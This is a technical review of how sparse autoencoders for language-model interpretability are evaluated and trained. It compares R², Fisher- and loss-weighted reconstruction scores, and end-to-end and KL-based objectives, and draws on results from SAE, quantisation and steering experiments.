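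Averaging removes most of this variation. Over random directions, (gᵀδ)² averages to ‖g‖²‖δ‖²/d, so squared length predicts the average well even though it predicts single cases badly. An SAE's score is an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so we can't tell from a weak correlation on single tokens whether R² ranks SAEs correctly.

Random vectors also differ from SAE errors. In the same paper, the loss gradient from layer 3 onwards was significantly larger along the difference between two real activations than along random directions, even when the random directions had the covariance of real activations. If SAE errors resemble such differences, their first-order terms should be larger than those of random vectors, though the higher-order terms that the gradient misses may be larger too. Olmo and colleagues argue that SAE errors are usually short enough to be in the range where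 the gradient worked best. They also list activation plateaus as a limitation.

### Removing single features

The closest comparison on a trained SAE is Picozzi's single-feature test on Pythia 410M. The Spearman correlation with the exact KL divergence was 0.896 for the feature's activation value alone and 0.997 for half the Fisher form, a difference of 0.101 (95 per cent interval 0.069 to 0.136). Picozzi selected the features on 18 contexts, tested them on 18 others, and computed each prediction before measuring the effect.

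Removing a feature changes the activation by the feature's value times its decoder direction. If all decoder directions have the same length, as they do in many TopK SAEs, ranking removals by activation value is the same as ranking them by squared error. The experiment then compares weighted with unweighted error. Weighted error predicts loss clearly better, with a correlation of 0.997 compared with 0.896, but unweighted error is already a good predictor. Under a rough normal approximation, weighted error puts about 98 per cent of pairs of removals in the right order, and unweighted error about 86 per cent.

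The gap could be larger or smaller for whole reconstruction errors. Length is a useful predictor for features because their values vary a lot, but two SAEs with the same sparsity may have errors of almost the same length, in which case weighting would matter more. But a whole error also mixes many directions, so differences in sensitivity partly average out, which would make weighting matter less.

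Picozzi also looked at the change in a selected token's probability. Attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of the probability change, compared with 0.525 for a ratio of the squared first-order effect to the Fisher form. The gradient is therefore the better predictor for one chosen token, which is consistent with the earlier derivation. Picozzi suggests investigating Fisher weighting for whole dictionaries but does not test it.

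Weighting the error may add little when SAEs have the same architecture. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. One SAE in each pair was trained with ordinary squared error, and the other with an added penalty for losing information that a newly fitted linear probe could read. Within each pair, normalised error differed by at most 0.31 per cent and KL divergence by only 1 to 2.6 per cent. Squared error nearly determined KL divergence here, even though the penalty was designed to move the error into different directions. Deshpande avoids calling the penalty a Fisher metric, so the experiment doesn't test Fisher weighting.

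The same pairs differed more on a narrower task. On prompts where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower with the SAEs that had the extra penalty, although their KL divergence on ordinary text was slightly better. A weighted score that predicted average KL divergence perfectly would not have reflected this drop in accuracy.

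### The proposed comparison

The February 2026 proposal comes from mongoobi, whose Pythia experiments had found R² exaggerating the larger model's advantage. The proposed score, "sensitivity-weighted distortion", is

SWD = E[(gᵀδ)²]

where g is the gradient of the cross-entropy at the patched layer. This is the empirical Fisher form. mongoobi planned to compute it for SAEs that varied in model, sparsity and training seed, and to rank five predictors of the patched-loss score: R², cosine similarity, 1/NMSE, 1/SWD and 1/|gᵀδ|. The ranking would use Pearson and Spearman correlations with bootstrap intervals, which come from repeating the calculation on randomly resampled data.

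The post states in advance how to interpret the result. If SWD predicts loss better than R², that supports the sensitivity explanation and gives evaluators a useful diagnostic. If it doesn't, the gap between R² and loss might come from the variance in R²'s denominator or from higher-order terms that a gradient doesn't capture. mongoobi expected the run to take 28 hours on a Mac. The post still described it as unfinished in June 2026, and no result seems to have appeared since.

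The plan would have needed some changes, because taking reciprocals can badly distort a Pearson correlation, although it only flips the sign of a Spearman correlation. If three SAEs have SWD values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the reciprocals are 100, 10 and 1, so the Pearson correlation depends mostly on the best SAE. Taking logarithms instead would space the three values evenly. The fifth predictor has a worse problem if the evaluator takes the reciprocal at each token before averaging. Tokens where gᵀδ happens to be near zero would then dominate the average, however badly the SAE reconstructs the rest.

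A later stage of the plan would approximate the pullback Fisher matrix using only the diagonal of F. This drops the off-diagonal terms, which cancel the diagonal ones when every logit rises by the same amount. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising all three logits by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, but half the diagonal quadratic form is 0.23 nats. Computing the variance of the logit changes directly avoids this error and takes little extra computation.

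### Designing the test

The scores need separate tests across tokens and across SAEs, because a score can do well on one and badly on the other. The token-level test is whether δᵀGδ identifies the tokens where a given SAE does the most damage. R² is not defined for a single token, so this test compares δᵀGδ with ‖δ‖² instead. The SAE-level test is whether the average score ranks SAEs in the same order as their average KL divergence. A score that gave every SAE the same set of per-token values could not rank them, even if it located the damage well in each one.

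A reasonable test on SAEs would use three language models, three layers in each, four SAE types, four sparsities and three training seeds, for a total of 432 SAEs. At nine minutes per SAE, as in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, patching them all would take about 65 hours. Training them would take much longer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) did a similar comparison, training 90 SAEs across three models, five architectures and six sparsities. It compared interpretability with usefulness for steering the model and found a Kendall correlation of about 0.298. Kendall's measure is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties the two rankings agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs.

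Public SAEs could replace some of the training. Zaher and colleagues worked with 844 Gemma Scope SAEs that cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These would be excellent for checking whether a weighted score works across depth, but weaker for testing ranking, because all 844 use JumpReLU and most layers have only two dictionary widths. At a fixed layer and sparsity, the comparison would often test whether a score ranks the wider dictionary higher, which R² can probably do as well.

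The grid should include end-to-end SAEs, because R² is known to misrank them against ordinary ones, but the evaluator should report results with and without them. If the weighted score predicts loss better than R² only when they are included, it is useful for comparing training objectives but adds little when all the SAEs are trained on squared error.

A weighted score could beat R² for reasons that have nothing to do with sensitive directions, so the test needs several baselines.

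| Baseline | What a win over it would show |
|---|---|
| Sparsity k alone | The score contains more than the number of active latents |
| R² | The score improves on current practice |
| R² without the top direction, as in Delisle and Tan | The gain isn't only due to one direction with most of the variance |
| Relative error norm | The gain isn't only due to pooling long and short activations |
| ‖g‖²‖δ‖² | The direction of the error matters, as well as how sensitive each token is |

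An evaluator who leaves out the last baseline could mistake an effect of difficult tokens for evidence about sensitive directions.

### Comparing SAEs at the same sparsity

Increasing k lowers the squared error, the weighted error and the increase in loss, so almost any score will correlate strongly with the loss if the SAEs have very different sparsities. This invented example has three types of SAE (A, B and C), each trained at three sparsities on the same layer. Each cell lists the values in the order A, B, C.

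| k | Unexplained variance (1 − R²) | Weighted score (nats) | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 |
| 256 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 |

At each sparsity k, the weighted score ranks the three SAEs correctly by loss increase, while R² ranks them in exactly the reverse order. After subtracting the mean at each k, the correlation with the loss increase is +1 for the weighted score and −1 for unexplained variance. Pooling all nine SAEs hides this reversal and makes R² look like the better predictor, with a Pearson correlation of 0.97 for unexplained variance and 0.82 for the weighted score. The pooled Spearman correlations, 0.80 and 0.92, happen to favour the weighted score, but they don't reveal the reversal either.

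The weighted score does worse in the pooled Pearson comparison because it underestimates the loss at k = 16, where the errors are largest, as expected if large errors cross the edge of an activation plateau. This underestimate matters for choosing k, but not for choosing between SAEs at the same k. For choosing k, however, a simpler baseline does better than either score. Predicting each SAE's loss increase as the average for its k, without using its reconstruction errors, gives a correlation of 0.99.

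*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports a pooled correlation of +0.47 between R² and the patched-loss score in the middle layers of its two Pythia models. This became −0.94 after the author subtracted the mean at each k. The same step gave +0.35 in the early layers and +0.98 in the late ones. The −0.94 is less precise than it looks because, with only two models at each k, subtracting the mean gives them equal and opposite values. The 12 points therefore contain just six differences, all with the same sign. The correlation also compares different models, whose R² denominators differ. A proper test has to fix the model and the layer as well as k.

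Fixing k takes some care with JumpReLU SAEs because training does not give them exactly the requested sparsity. Zaher and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each layer's results and read off values at a common k. An evaluator could do the same for the loss increase and for every score. Matching on reconstruction error is harder. In one comparison, Deshpande set a target band for normalised error and trained five candidates, but none fell inside it, so the comparison stayed unresolved.

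### Labels shared by the score and the loss

A gradient computed using the actual next token as the label shares that label with the loss change it is supposed to predict. This can produce a high correlation that has little to do with reconstruction quality.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.99 and token B a probability of 0.01, and an SAE's error raises A's logit by 0.1 relative to B's. If A comes next, the loss falls by 0.001 nats and the squared gradient term (gᵀδ)² is 0.000001. If B comes next, the loss rises by 0.099 nats and (gᵀδ)² is 0.0098. The KL divergence is about 0.00005 nats in both cases. Over a long text with many such contexts, (gᵀδ)² would predict the size of the loss change perfectly, because both are large wherever the next token is surprising. It would do so even though the SAE distorts the model's predictions equally in every context.

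In the GPT-2 experiment with random perturbations, part of the gradient's advantage comes from using the label, because |gᵀδ| contains information about which token came next and the perturbation's length does not. This advantage is legitimate for explaining the loss on a known token, but it does not help measure how much an SAE changes the model's predictions.

Using KL divergence as the target removes most of the problem. Evaluators who also want to predict cross-entropy can use labels sampled from the model or the exact Fisher form. For averages over a whole SAE, they can compute the score on one half of the held-out text and the loss increase on the other, so that an unusual token can't raise both numbers.

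At single tokens, the noise from sampled labels or random signs can make a good score look bad. Even a perfect score, if estimated from one random-sign draw at its noisiest, would have a Pearson correlation of at most 0.58 with the true values, however much those values varied between tokens. Comparisons at single tokens should therefore use the exact score.

### Scale and outliers

A plot of measured against predicted KL divergence on logarithmic axes can show whether a weighted score in nats gives the right number, which correlation cannot do because it ignores scale. If the predictions are off by a constant factor, the line shifts, while a slope other than 1 means that the factor changes with the size of the error. For the steering comparison described earlier, Picozzi reports a median ratio of measured to predicted values of 0.967 and a slope of 0.982 over 3,515 measurements. An SAE evaluation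 could report the same two numbers for each SAE type, alongside the correlations.

Outliers affect Pearson correlations most when each data point is a single token. In the earlier example, one token in a hundred had a loss increase of 5 nats and the rest about 0.01. If a score matched that token's loss increase but was unrelated to the small variations among the other 99, the Pearson correlation would be above 0.999 and the Spearman correlation about 0.03.

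Neither number is a very good answer to the practical question. It would help to rank the tokens by score and report what share of the total loss increase falls on the top 1 per cent. In the example this share would be 83 per cent, so the score would be very good for locating most of the damage. It would be useless for the other 99 per cent of tokens, which reporting the Spearman correlation among them would show.

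### Uncertainty between seeds

Most published intervals are computed by resampling tokens or sequences with the trained SAEs held fixed, so they cover uncertainty about the text but not variation between training runs. Deshpande's results show how much this omission can matter. The table gives the KL divergence of the SAE with the extra penalty divided by that of its ordinary partner, measured on 2,048 sequences.

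| Seed | KL ratio | 95 per cent interval from resampling sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9905 | 0.9880 to 0.9929 |
| 1 | 0.9744 | 0.9720 to 0.9768 |
| 2 | 0.9777 | 0.9755 to 0.9800 |

Each interval lies clearly below 1, but the first does not overlap with the other two, so the results vary between seeds by more than the uncertainty due to the text. If the three ratios are treated as the data, their mean is 0.981 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.960 to 1.002, which includes 1, so the improvement is no longer certain. Deshpande acknowledges that the published intervals are conditional on the trained pairs.

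The rest of that design is worth copying. Both SAEs in a pair started from the same initial weights and were trained on the same tokens in the same order, which removes some of the variation between runs. Deshpande also fixed the metric, the sample size and the margin for success before opening the text used for the final test. A weighted score has several tunable settings, such as the damping or the number of draws, while R² has none. Choosing those settings on the SAEs used for the final comparison would give the weighted score an unfair advantage.

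With four SAE types and three seeds, the proposed grid has 12 SAEs for each combination of model, layer and sparsity. The standard error of a Spearman correlation from 12 unrelated pairs is about 0.3, far too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9. Averaging over the 36 combinations would reduce it to about 0.05 if they were independent, which they aren't quite. The evaluator should therefore estimate the difference between the two scores' correlations on the same SAEs, since much of the noise is common to both, and compute the interval for this difference by resampling whole training seeds along with the text.

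If the weighted score fails to beat relative error norm, the scaling check would help explain why. If the score predicts the KL divergence of shortened errors but not of full-length ones, the sensitivities may still matter. If it predicts both well and relative error norm does just as well, the SAEs do not differ enough in where their errors fall for the weighting to help, and relative error norm is good enough for ranking them.

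## What happens when the weighted error is optimised

Researchers have rarely tested whether weighted scores predict loss, but they have often used objectives that take the later layers into account to train SAEs and compress models. If a weighting predicts how much an error raises the loss, an SAE trained to minimise the weighted error should raise the loss less than one trained on squared error with the same number of active latents.

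This evidence is indirect. A new objective can improve results for other reasons, such as extra computation. Optimising a score also tends to produce errors whose harm the score underestimates, so a score that ranks ordinary SAEs well may still be a poor training target.

The weighting matters only because some error has to remain. In the earlier two-direction example, losing either direction does the same harm. If an SAE can keep only one, squared-error training always drops direction 2, because that leaves a squared error of 1 instead of 100. Sparsity forces this kind of choice in an SAE, as does a limited number of bits in a quantised model.

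### SAEs trained on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with three objectives, each combined with a penalty on large latents:

1. the squared error ‖δ‖², as usual;
2. the KL divergence between the original and patched outputs, which they call end-to-end training;
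3. the KL divergence plus the squared error between the original and patched activations at later layers.

Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and was trained on about 410 million tokens. The table gives the loss increase in nats for SAEs of similar sparsity, with the average number of active latents in brackets.

| Layer | Squared error | KL divergence | KL plus later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
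| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

Training on KL divergence cut the loss increase by 57 per cent at layers 2 and 6, and by 35 per cent at layer 10, where the SAE also had 17 per cent fewer active latents. In another comparison at layer 6, the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5 active latents to match the loss increase of a standard SAE with 69.4.

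Extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but Braun and colleagues found that neither doubling the training text nor enlarging the dictionary by two thirds noticeably improved the standard SAEs.

Squared-error training therefore leaves a lot of avoidable loss at a given sparsity. The size of that loss indicates how much a better weighting might gain. A Fisher or Hessian weighting may not gain as much, because end-to-end training runs the later layers at every step and minimises the KL divergence directly, including the higher-order terms that a quadratic form omits.

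End-to-end training also rules out the usual practice of storing activations once, shuffling them and reusing them for many SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, avoided most of this cost by training on squared error and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The objective for this final stage is

½(‖δ‖² + α KL)

where α changes at every batch to keep the two terms equally large. Without it, the balance would depend heavily on the model and layer, because the ratio of the two losses varied from 50 to 1,000.

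The short final stage reduced the loss increase by 20 to 50 per cent. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at k = 20, where it had not finished converging. At k = 160, SAEs trained only on squared error did about as well as the end-to-end ones, perhaps because a less sparse SAE has less error left to redistribute.

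Fine-tuning seems to correct a simple error. When Karvonen restricted the changes to the SAE's weights to matrices of rank 2, fine-tuning gave more than half of the improvement. Adding a low-rank linear map to the output of an unchanged SAE gave about 60 per cent of the improvement, and combining this map with full fine-tuning added very little. We would expect these results if a few sensitive directions caused much of the avoidable loss. But Karvonen did not identify the directions, so some other simple fault in the reconstructions could also explain the results.

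For small errors, KL fine-tuning has a familiar form. Replacing the KL divergence with ½δᵀGδ gives

‖δ‖² + α KL ≈ δᵀ(I + ½αG)δ

This is a strongly damped Fisher form, with ordinary squared error making up half of the total. Of these SAE experiments, it comes closest to minimising a Fisher-weighted error, although the errors at low k may be too large for the approximation to hold.

A cleaner test would fine-tune on ‖δ‖² plus a multiple of (gᵀδ)², using gradients computed for labels sampled from the model. Each gradient could be stored with its activation, so the data could still be shuffled and reused. If this gave most of the improvement from KL fine-tuning, it would be good evidence for the quadratic form. Olmo and colleagues mention that including gradients in the SAE's training loss tends to be unstable and compute-intensive, but they give no figures.

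### Gradient-selected and decoder-preserving SAEs

Olmo and colleagues use the gradient to choose latents instead. Where TopK keeps the k largest latents aᵢ, their SAEs keep the k latents with the largest values of

aᵢ(1 + β|gᵀdᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction and g is the gradient of the cross-entropy. The product aᵢ|gᵀdᵢ| is the size of the first-order loss change from removing latent i. With β = 100,000, this part of the formula outweighs the plain value whenever |gᵀdᵢ| exceeds 0.00001. The training loss is still the squared error, so the SAE learns to reconstruct activations from latents that affect the model's loss.

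On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs raised the loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same k, mainly at higher values of k, and had about the same normalised error. They also had fewer dead latents than TopK SAEs, counting a latent as dead if it was inactive for five consecutive batches. At k = 32, 34 per cent of their latents were dead, compared with 43 per cent for TopK and 29 per cent for end-to-end SAEs. The gradient-selected SAE therefore had about 16 per cent more working latents than the TopK one, which could account for part of its advantage. The SAEs were also trained on only about 14 million tokens, close to the 10 million that left many latents unused in the Pythia experiments.

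The gain may have another explanation, because g depends on the token that actually comes next. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, one latent raises A's logit, another equally large latent raises B's, and the SAE can keep only one of them. If A comes next, the gradient is −0.7 for A's logit and 0.3 for B's, so the SAE keeps A's latent; if B comes next, it keeps B's. If the evaluation selects latents in the same way, as the formula implies, the code contains information about the next token, and the patched loss can fall without the reconstruction becoming more faithful. Measuring KL divergence, or sampling the labels from the model, would show how much of the gain remains without this effect.

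Olmo and colleagues have separate evidence that the selection favours influential directions. When they added a latent's decoder direction to an activation, the probability of the tokens it pointed towards rose on average more than five times as much as with TopK latents.

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs minimise a quadratic form that does not come from the language model's later layers. Their training loss adds a second term to the squared error. For each batch of activations, this term penalises the squared difference between the predictions that two regularised linear probes would make if they were fitted to the same targets, one using the original activations and the other using their reconstructions. In the language-model experiments, the targets are random directions.

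This penalty weakens the preference for high-variance directions but does not reverse it. In a simplified setting where only the reconstruction's rank is limited, dropping a direction with variance v adds (v/(v + λ))² to the penalty, where λ is the regularisation strength. With λ = 1 and the variances of 100 and 1 from the two-direction example, the increases are 0.98 and 0.25. Dropping direction 1 therefore raises the penalty about four times as much as dropping direction 2, whereas it raises squared error a hundred times as much. Neither objective accounts for how strongly the model reacts to direction 2.

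Because the probes are refitted, the penalty also ignores rotations. If every reconstruction were a rotated copy of its activation, a new probe could undo the rotation and the penalty would be zero. But the language model's fixed weights could not undo it, so the output would be badly wrong. The squared-error term prevents this.

In the three matched pairs of GPT-2 SAEs described earlier, the penalty reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent but reduced the KL divergence by only about 2 per cent. End-to-end training in the same model cut the loss increase by 35 to 57 per cent. The comparison is rough because the layers and sparsities differ, but a weighting that leaves out the later layers seems to remove very little of the avoidable loss.

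| Method | What the training uses | Fisher or Hessian form? | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAEs | KL divergence | No, the divergence itself | Loss increase 35–57% lower |
| KL fine-tuning | Squared error, then squared error plus KL divergence | No, but close to a damped Fisher form for small errors | Loss increase 20–50% lower |
| Gradient-selected SAEs | Squared error, with a first-order term to choose latents | No | Loss increase slightly lower |
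| Decoder-preserving SAEs | Squared error plus disagreement between refitted probes | A quadratic form, but not one based on the later layers | KL divergence about 2% lower |

### Output weighting in quantisation

Quantisation researchers have used the quadratic form itself. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Rounding the weights changes W by ΔW and the layer's output by ΔWx. This output is an activation, so its error has the same approximate effect on the loss as an SAE error:

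½ E[(ΔWx)ᵀ M (ΔWx)]

Here M describes how the loss reacts to the layer's output, and the average runs over tokens.

GPTQ, a widely used method, sets M to the identity. It rounds one column of W at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. Xu shows that GPTQ's objective follows from the weighted one if we assume that loss gradients are equally likely to point in any output direction and have the same length at every token.

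The identity makes the calculation much easier. Let C be the average of xxᵀ and ΔWᵢ row i of ΔW. With M = I, the objective is

Σᵢ ΔWᵢ C ΔWᵢᵀ

so each row is a separate problem, every row uses the same matrix C, and C needs no backward passes. With a full M, the objective becomes Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ ΔWᵢ C ΔWⱼᵀ, and the best rounding of one row depends on the errors in the others. A diagonal M would not change GPTQ's answer, because it only multiplies each row's objective by a constant. To make a difference, a weighting has to include interactions between output coordinates or differences between tokens.

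Xu's own method accounts for differences between tokens by replacing C with the average of ‖g‖²xxᵀ. In simulations with 4-bit weights, the weighted error fell from 0.171 to 0.054 of its value under simple rounding, while the ordinary squared output error rose from 0.170 to 0.712. Xu calls the weighted error "excess loss", but the method minimises this quantity directly, so its fall doesn't show whether it predicts a language model's loss. The simulations do show that a weighted method can reduce the weighted error while increasing the squared error about fourfold.

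Song and colleagues tested this on real models. They quantised Qwen3 8B to 2 bits and gave each layer a rank-64 adapter, a small correction matrix that reduces the output error. Because all output coordinates share the limited rank, both the diagonal and the off-diagonal entries of M can affect the result. In an ablation, they compared setting M to the identity with setting it to the full empirical Fisher matrix.

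The ablation also varies the definition of the output error. A "symmetric" target compares the original and quantised weights on the same inputs. An "asymmetric" target compares the outputs that the two models produce, so it also includes errors carried forward from earlier layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better. Quantisation raised the model's perplexity from 9.73 to 12.43 on WikiText-2 and from 15.24 to 19.19 on C4.

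| Target | Output weighting | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Identity | 12.34 | 19.13 |
| Symmetric | Fisher | 12.26 | 19.04 |
| Asymmetric | Identity | 12.50 | 19.33 |
| Asymmetric | Fisher | 12.48 | 19.33 |
| Asymmetric, plus a gradient step | Fisher | 10.26 | 17.17 |

With the symmetric target, changing only the weighting lowered the loss by 0.0065 nats on WikiText-2 and 0.0047 on C4, which is between 2 and 3 per cent of the remaining damage. The difference was smaller with the asymmetric target.

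Song and colleagues attribute the much lower perplexity of 10.26 to combining the asymmetric target with the Fisher matrix. But this figure also includes the second stage of their method, and a separate comparison gives 12.48 for the first stage alone. They present the ablation as a test of the first stage. If the rows with identity weighting leave out the second stage, nearly all of the improvement comes from that stage, not the weighting. If those rows include it, the weighting matters a great deal, but only in combination with the other changes.

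The second stage uses the signed gradient of the cross-entropy to move the adapter towards lower loss on the calibration text, so it is not a reconstruction method. At 4 bits the final model has a perplexity of 8.22 on WikiText-2, compared with 9.73 for the original model, and its perplexity is also lower than the original's on C4. Perplexity therefore doesn't show whether the second stage brings the model closer to the original's output distribution, though KL divergence would.

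The small effect of the weighting is at most weak evidence against it, because the adapter itself did little with the symmetric target. It lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 12.43 to 12.34 with the identity matrix and to 12.26 with the Fisher matrix, so the weighting nearly doubled a very small gain. But three published methods that also use the identity matrix reached 12.15 to 12.22, so differences in implementation matter more here than the weighting does.

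Another baseline in the same experiments, LQ-LoRA, uses a diagonal approximation to the Fisher matrix and did noticeably better than those three methods.

| Setting | Measure | Three methods with identity weighting | LQ-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 2 bits | C4 perplexity | 18.91–18.98 | 17.95 |
| Qwen3 4B, 2 bits | C4 perplexity | 27.67–27.81 | 23.34 |
| Qwen3 8B, 4 bits | C4 perplexity | 15.53–15.55 | 15.46 |
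| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits, simple rounding | Average accuracy on seven tasks | 62.2–62.3% | 61.5% |

The gain is large at 2 bits, almost disappears at 4 bits, and turns into a small loss on the Llama model. LQ-LoRA also treats the layer's inputs differently, so the weighting may not be responsible. If the weighting were responsible, the full Fisher matrix should do at least as well as a diagonal approximation, but the first stage of Song and colleagues' method did worse than LQ-LoRA on Qwen3 8B.

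Their second stage also shows the risk of minimising a local approximation. The best results came from limiting the correction to 20 or 30 per cent of the size of the existing adapter, instead of using the full correction calculated from the quadratic model. Allowing a correction as large as the adapter went beyond the range where the quadratic model was accurate. An SAE trained on δᵀGδ might need a similar limit, and keeping a squared-error term in the objective would be a simple way to provide one.

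These experiments also use one matrix averaged over tokens, so they do not test whether it helps to weight each error by the sensitivity at its own token.

### Steering with and without the Fisher matrix

Steering allows a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can replace G with the identity without changing the rest of the method. *FishBack* made this comparison with its own method for steering towards a target concept. The Fisher version reduced off-target KL divergence, a measure of side effects, by median factors of 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 on the three language models tested.

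A short derivation shows where such a gain comes from. Let t be the gradient of the target with respect to the activation, and suppose both methods must achieve the same first-order change, tᵀδ = c. The shortest step that does this is proportional to t, while the step that minimises ½δᵀGδ is proportional to G⁻¹t. For small steps, the ratio of their KL divergences is

(tᵀGt)(tᵀG⁻¹t) / ‖t‖⁴

This ratio is at least 1, and equals 1 when t is an eigenvector of G. With sensitivities of 0.01 and 1 and t = (1, 1), the ratio is 25.5. The factors in *FishBack* are much smaller, even though G's eigenvalues in GPT-2 differ by far more than a factor of 100. This may be partly because a target's gradient consists of directions that affect the output, so it tends to lie among the sensitive ones. Damping and large steps would also reduce the gain.

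This result shows SAE evaluators that G can correctly rank two perturbations that have the same effect on the target but different side effects, including in models with 8 billion parameters. However, the steering method optimises its perturbation for a low score. Training an SAE on squared error does not optimise for this score, so the scores of two ordinary SAEs may differ much less.

### Errors in directions that seem inert

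The main objection to loss-weighted scores is that they barely penalise large errors in directions that have little effect on the loss on the test text. Suppose a direction has a variance of 1, a sensitivity of 1 in one context in a thousand and a sensitivity of zero everywhere else. An SAE that drops this direction raises the loss by 0.5 nats in the contexts where it matters, but by only 0.0005 nats on average, which an evaluator would hardly notice. If the test text has no such contexts, the SAE gets a perfect score for that direction.

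The end-to-end SAEs illustrate the objection because their large squared errors persist in later layers, even though the output stays close to the original. Braun and colleagues measured the average length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the activation, in SAEs with similar loss increases. They excluded the first position, where GPT-2's activations are unusually long.

| Layer | Squared error | KL divergence | KL plus later layers |
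|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

At layer 10, the reconstructions from the KL-trained SAE average only 15 per cent of the length of the activations, so the average error is at least 85 per cent as long as the activation. Later layers normalise the residual stream before using it, which undoes much of the shrinkage. But each layer also adds its own output to the stream, and when the activation is too short, those additions are too large relative to it. These SAEs also reconstruct the direction of the activation less accurately.

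The poor reconstruction could mean that the patched model reaches the same predictions through a different computation, so an SAE might explain a computation that the original model does not perform. Two other results support this concern. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on KL divergence learned quite different features when the random seed changed, while those trained on squared error learned similar ones. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce almost the same output. The KL divergence also spikes when the error vectors of end-to-end SAEs are long enough, as noted earlier.

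Average KL divergence can also hide damage to specific abilities, as it did on Deshpande's name-completion task. In Karvonen's experiments, end-to-end SAEs had about the same cross-entropy as those trained on squared error with a short KL stage, but scored notably lower on several *SAEBench* tests of whether latents isolate particular concepts. Karvonen suggests the lack of shuffled activations might be responsible. However, every SAE in that comparison was trained on the text in the same order, so the lack of shuffling would explain the gap only if it harms KL training more.

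Braun and colleagues' reply to the objection is their third objective, which adds the squared error at later layers. For small errors, this also amounts to a change in the weighting. Let Jₖ be the Jacobian from h to the activation at a later layer k. The squared error at that layer is about δᵀJₖᵀJₖδ, so the complete objective is approximately

δᵀ(½G + c Σₖ JₖᵀJₖ)δ

where c sets the strength of the extra terms. Under this score, a direction is harmless only if it changes neither the output nor the activations in between. The residual stream carries an error forward unless a later layer removes it, so few directions qualify.

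The extra terms worked fairly well. In later layers, the patched model's activations were almost as close to the original as with standard SAEs, and features were again similar across seeds. The extra terms had little effect on the loss. At layer 2 the loss increase was slightly lower than with KL divergence alone, and at layer 6 it rose from 0.099 to 0.124 nats, with three fewer active latents. At layer 10 the reconstructions were still much too short, perhaps because Braun and colleagues gave the extra terms only a fiftieth of the weight they had at the other two layers.

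These terms do not fully answer the objection, because they are computed on the same training data as the KL divergence, and a feature that never occurs in that data contributes to neither. They also bring back some of the weakness of squared error, since they penalise changes at later layers whether or not those changes matter.

A simpler safeguard for an evaluator is to report R² alongside the KL divergence or the weighted score. R² counts every direction in which the activations vary, even those the model does not use on the test text. It can also distinguish between SAEs with nearly the same loss. Karvonen fine-tuned one SAE on KL divergence alone and another on KL divergence plus squared error. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but the first had a much higher squared error, so the second is the safer choice. The patched run also produces the activations at later layers,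 so an evaluator can report the squared error there with almost no extra computation.

A low R² is a warning sign, but it doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the SAE. At layer 10 of GPT-2, Braun and colleagues found a group of 593 features in the standard SAE that pointed away from the direction with the most variance. The SAE trained with the later-layer terms had only two features in that group. The latter SAE reconstructed the component along this direction well at the first position (correlation with the original of 0.996) but badly at other positions (0.262).

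To test whether this error mattered, they replaced the component at every position after the first with its value from an unrelated text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, less than for any of the next 29 highest-variance directions. The weighted SAE had therefore lost very little by ignoring this direction, while the standard SAE had used hundreds of features to represent it.

An evaluator who finds a low KL divergence together with a low R² can run the same test. They can first recompute R² after normalising the activations and reconstructions, which removes the effect of shrinkage. They can then find the directions that the SAE reconstructs worst, swap the activation's component along each one for its value from another text, and measure the KL divergence. Running the test on code, other languages and long documents as well as ordinary prose makes it more likely to catch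 a direction that matters only in some contexts.
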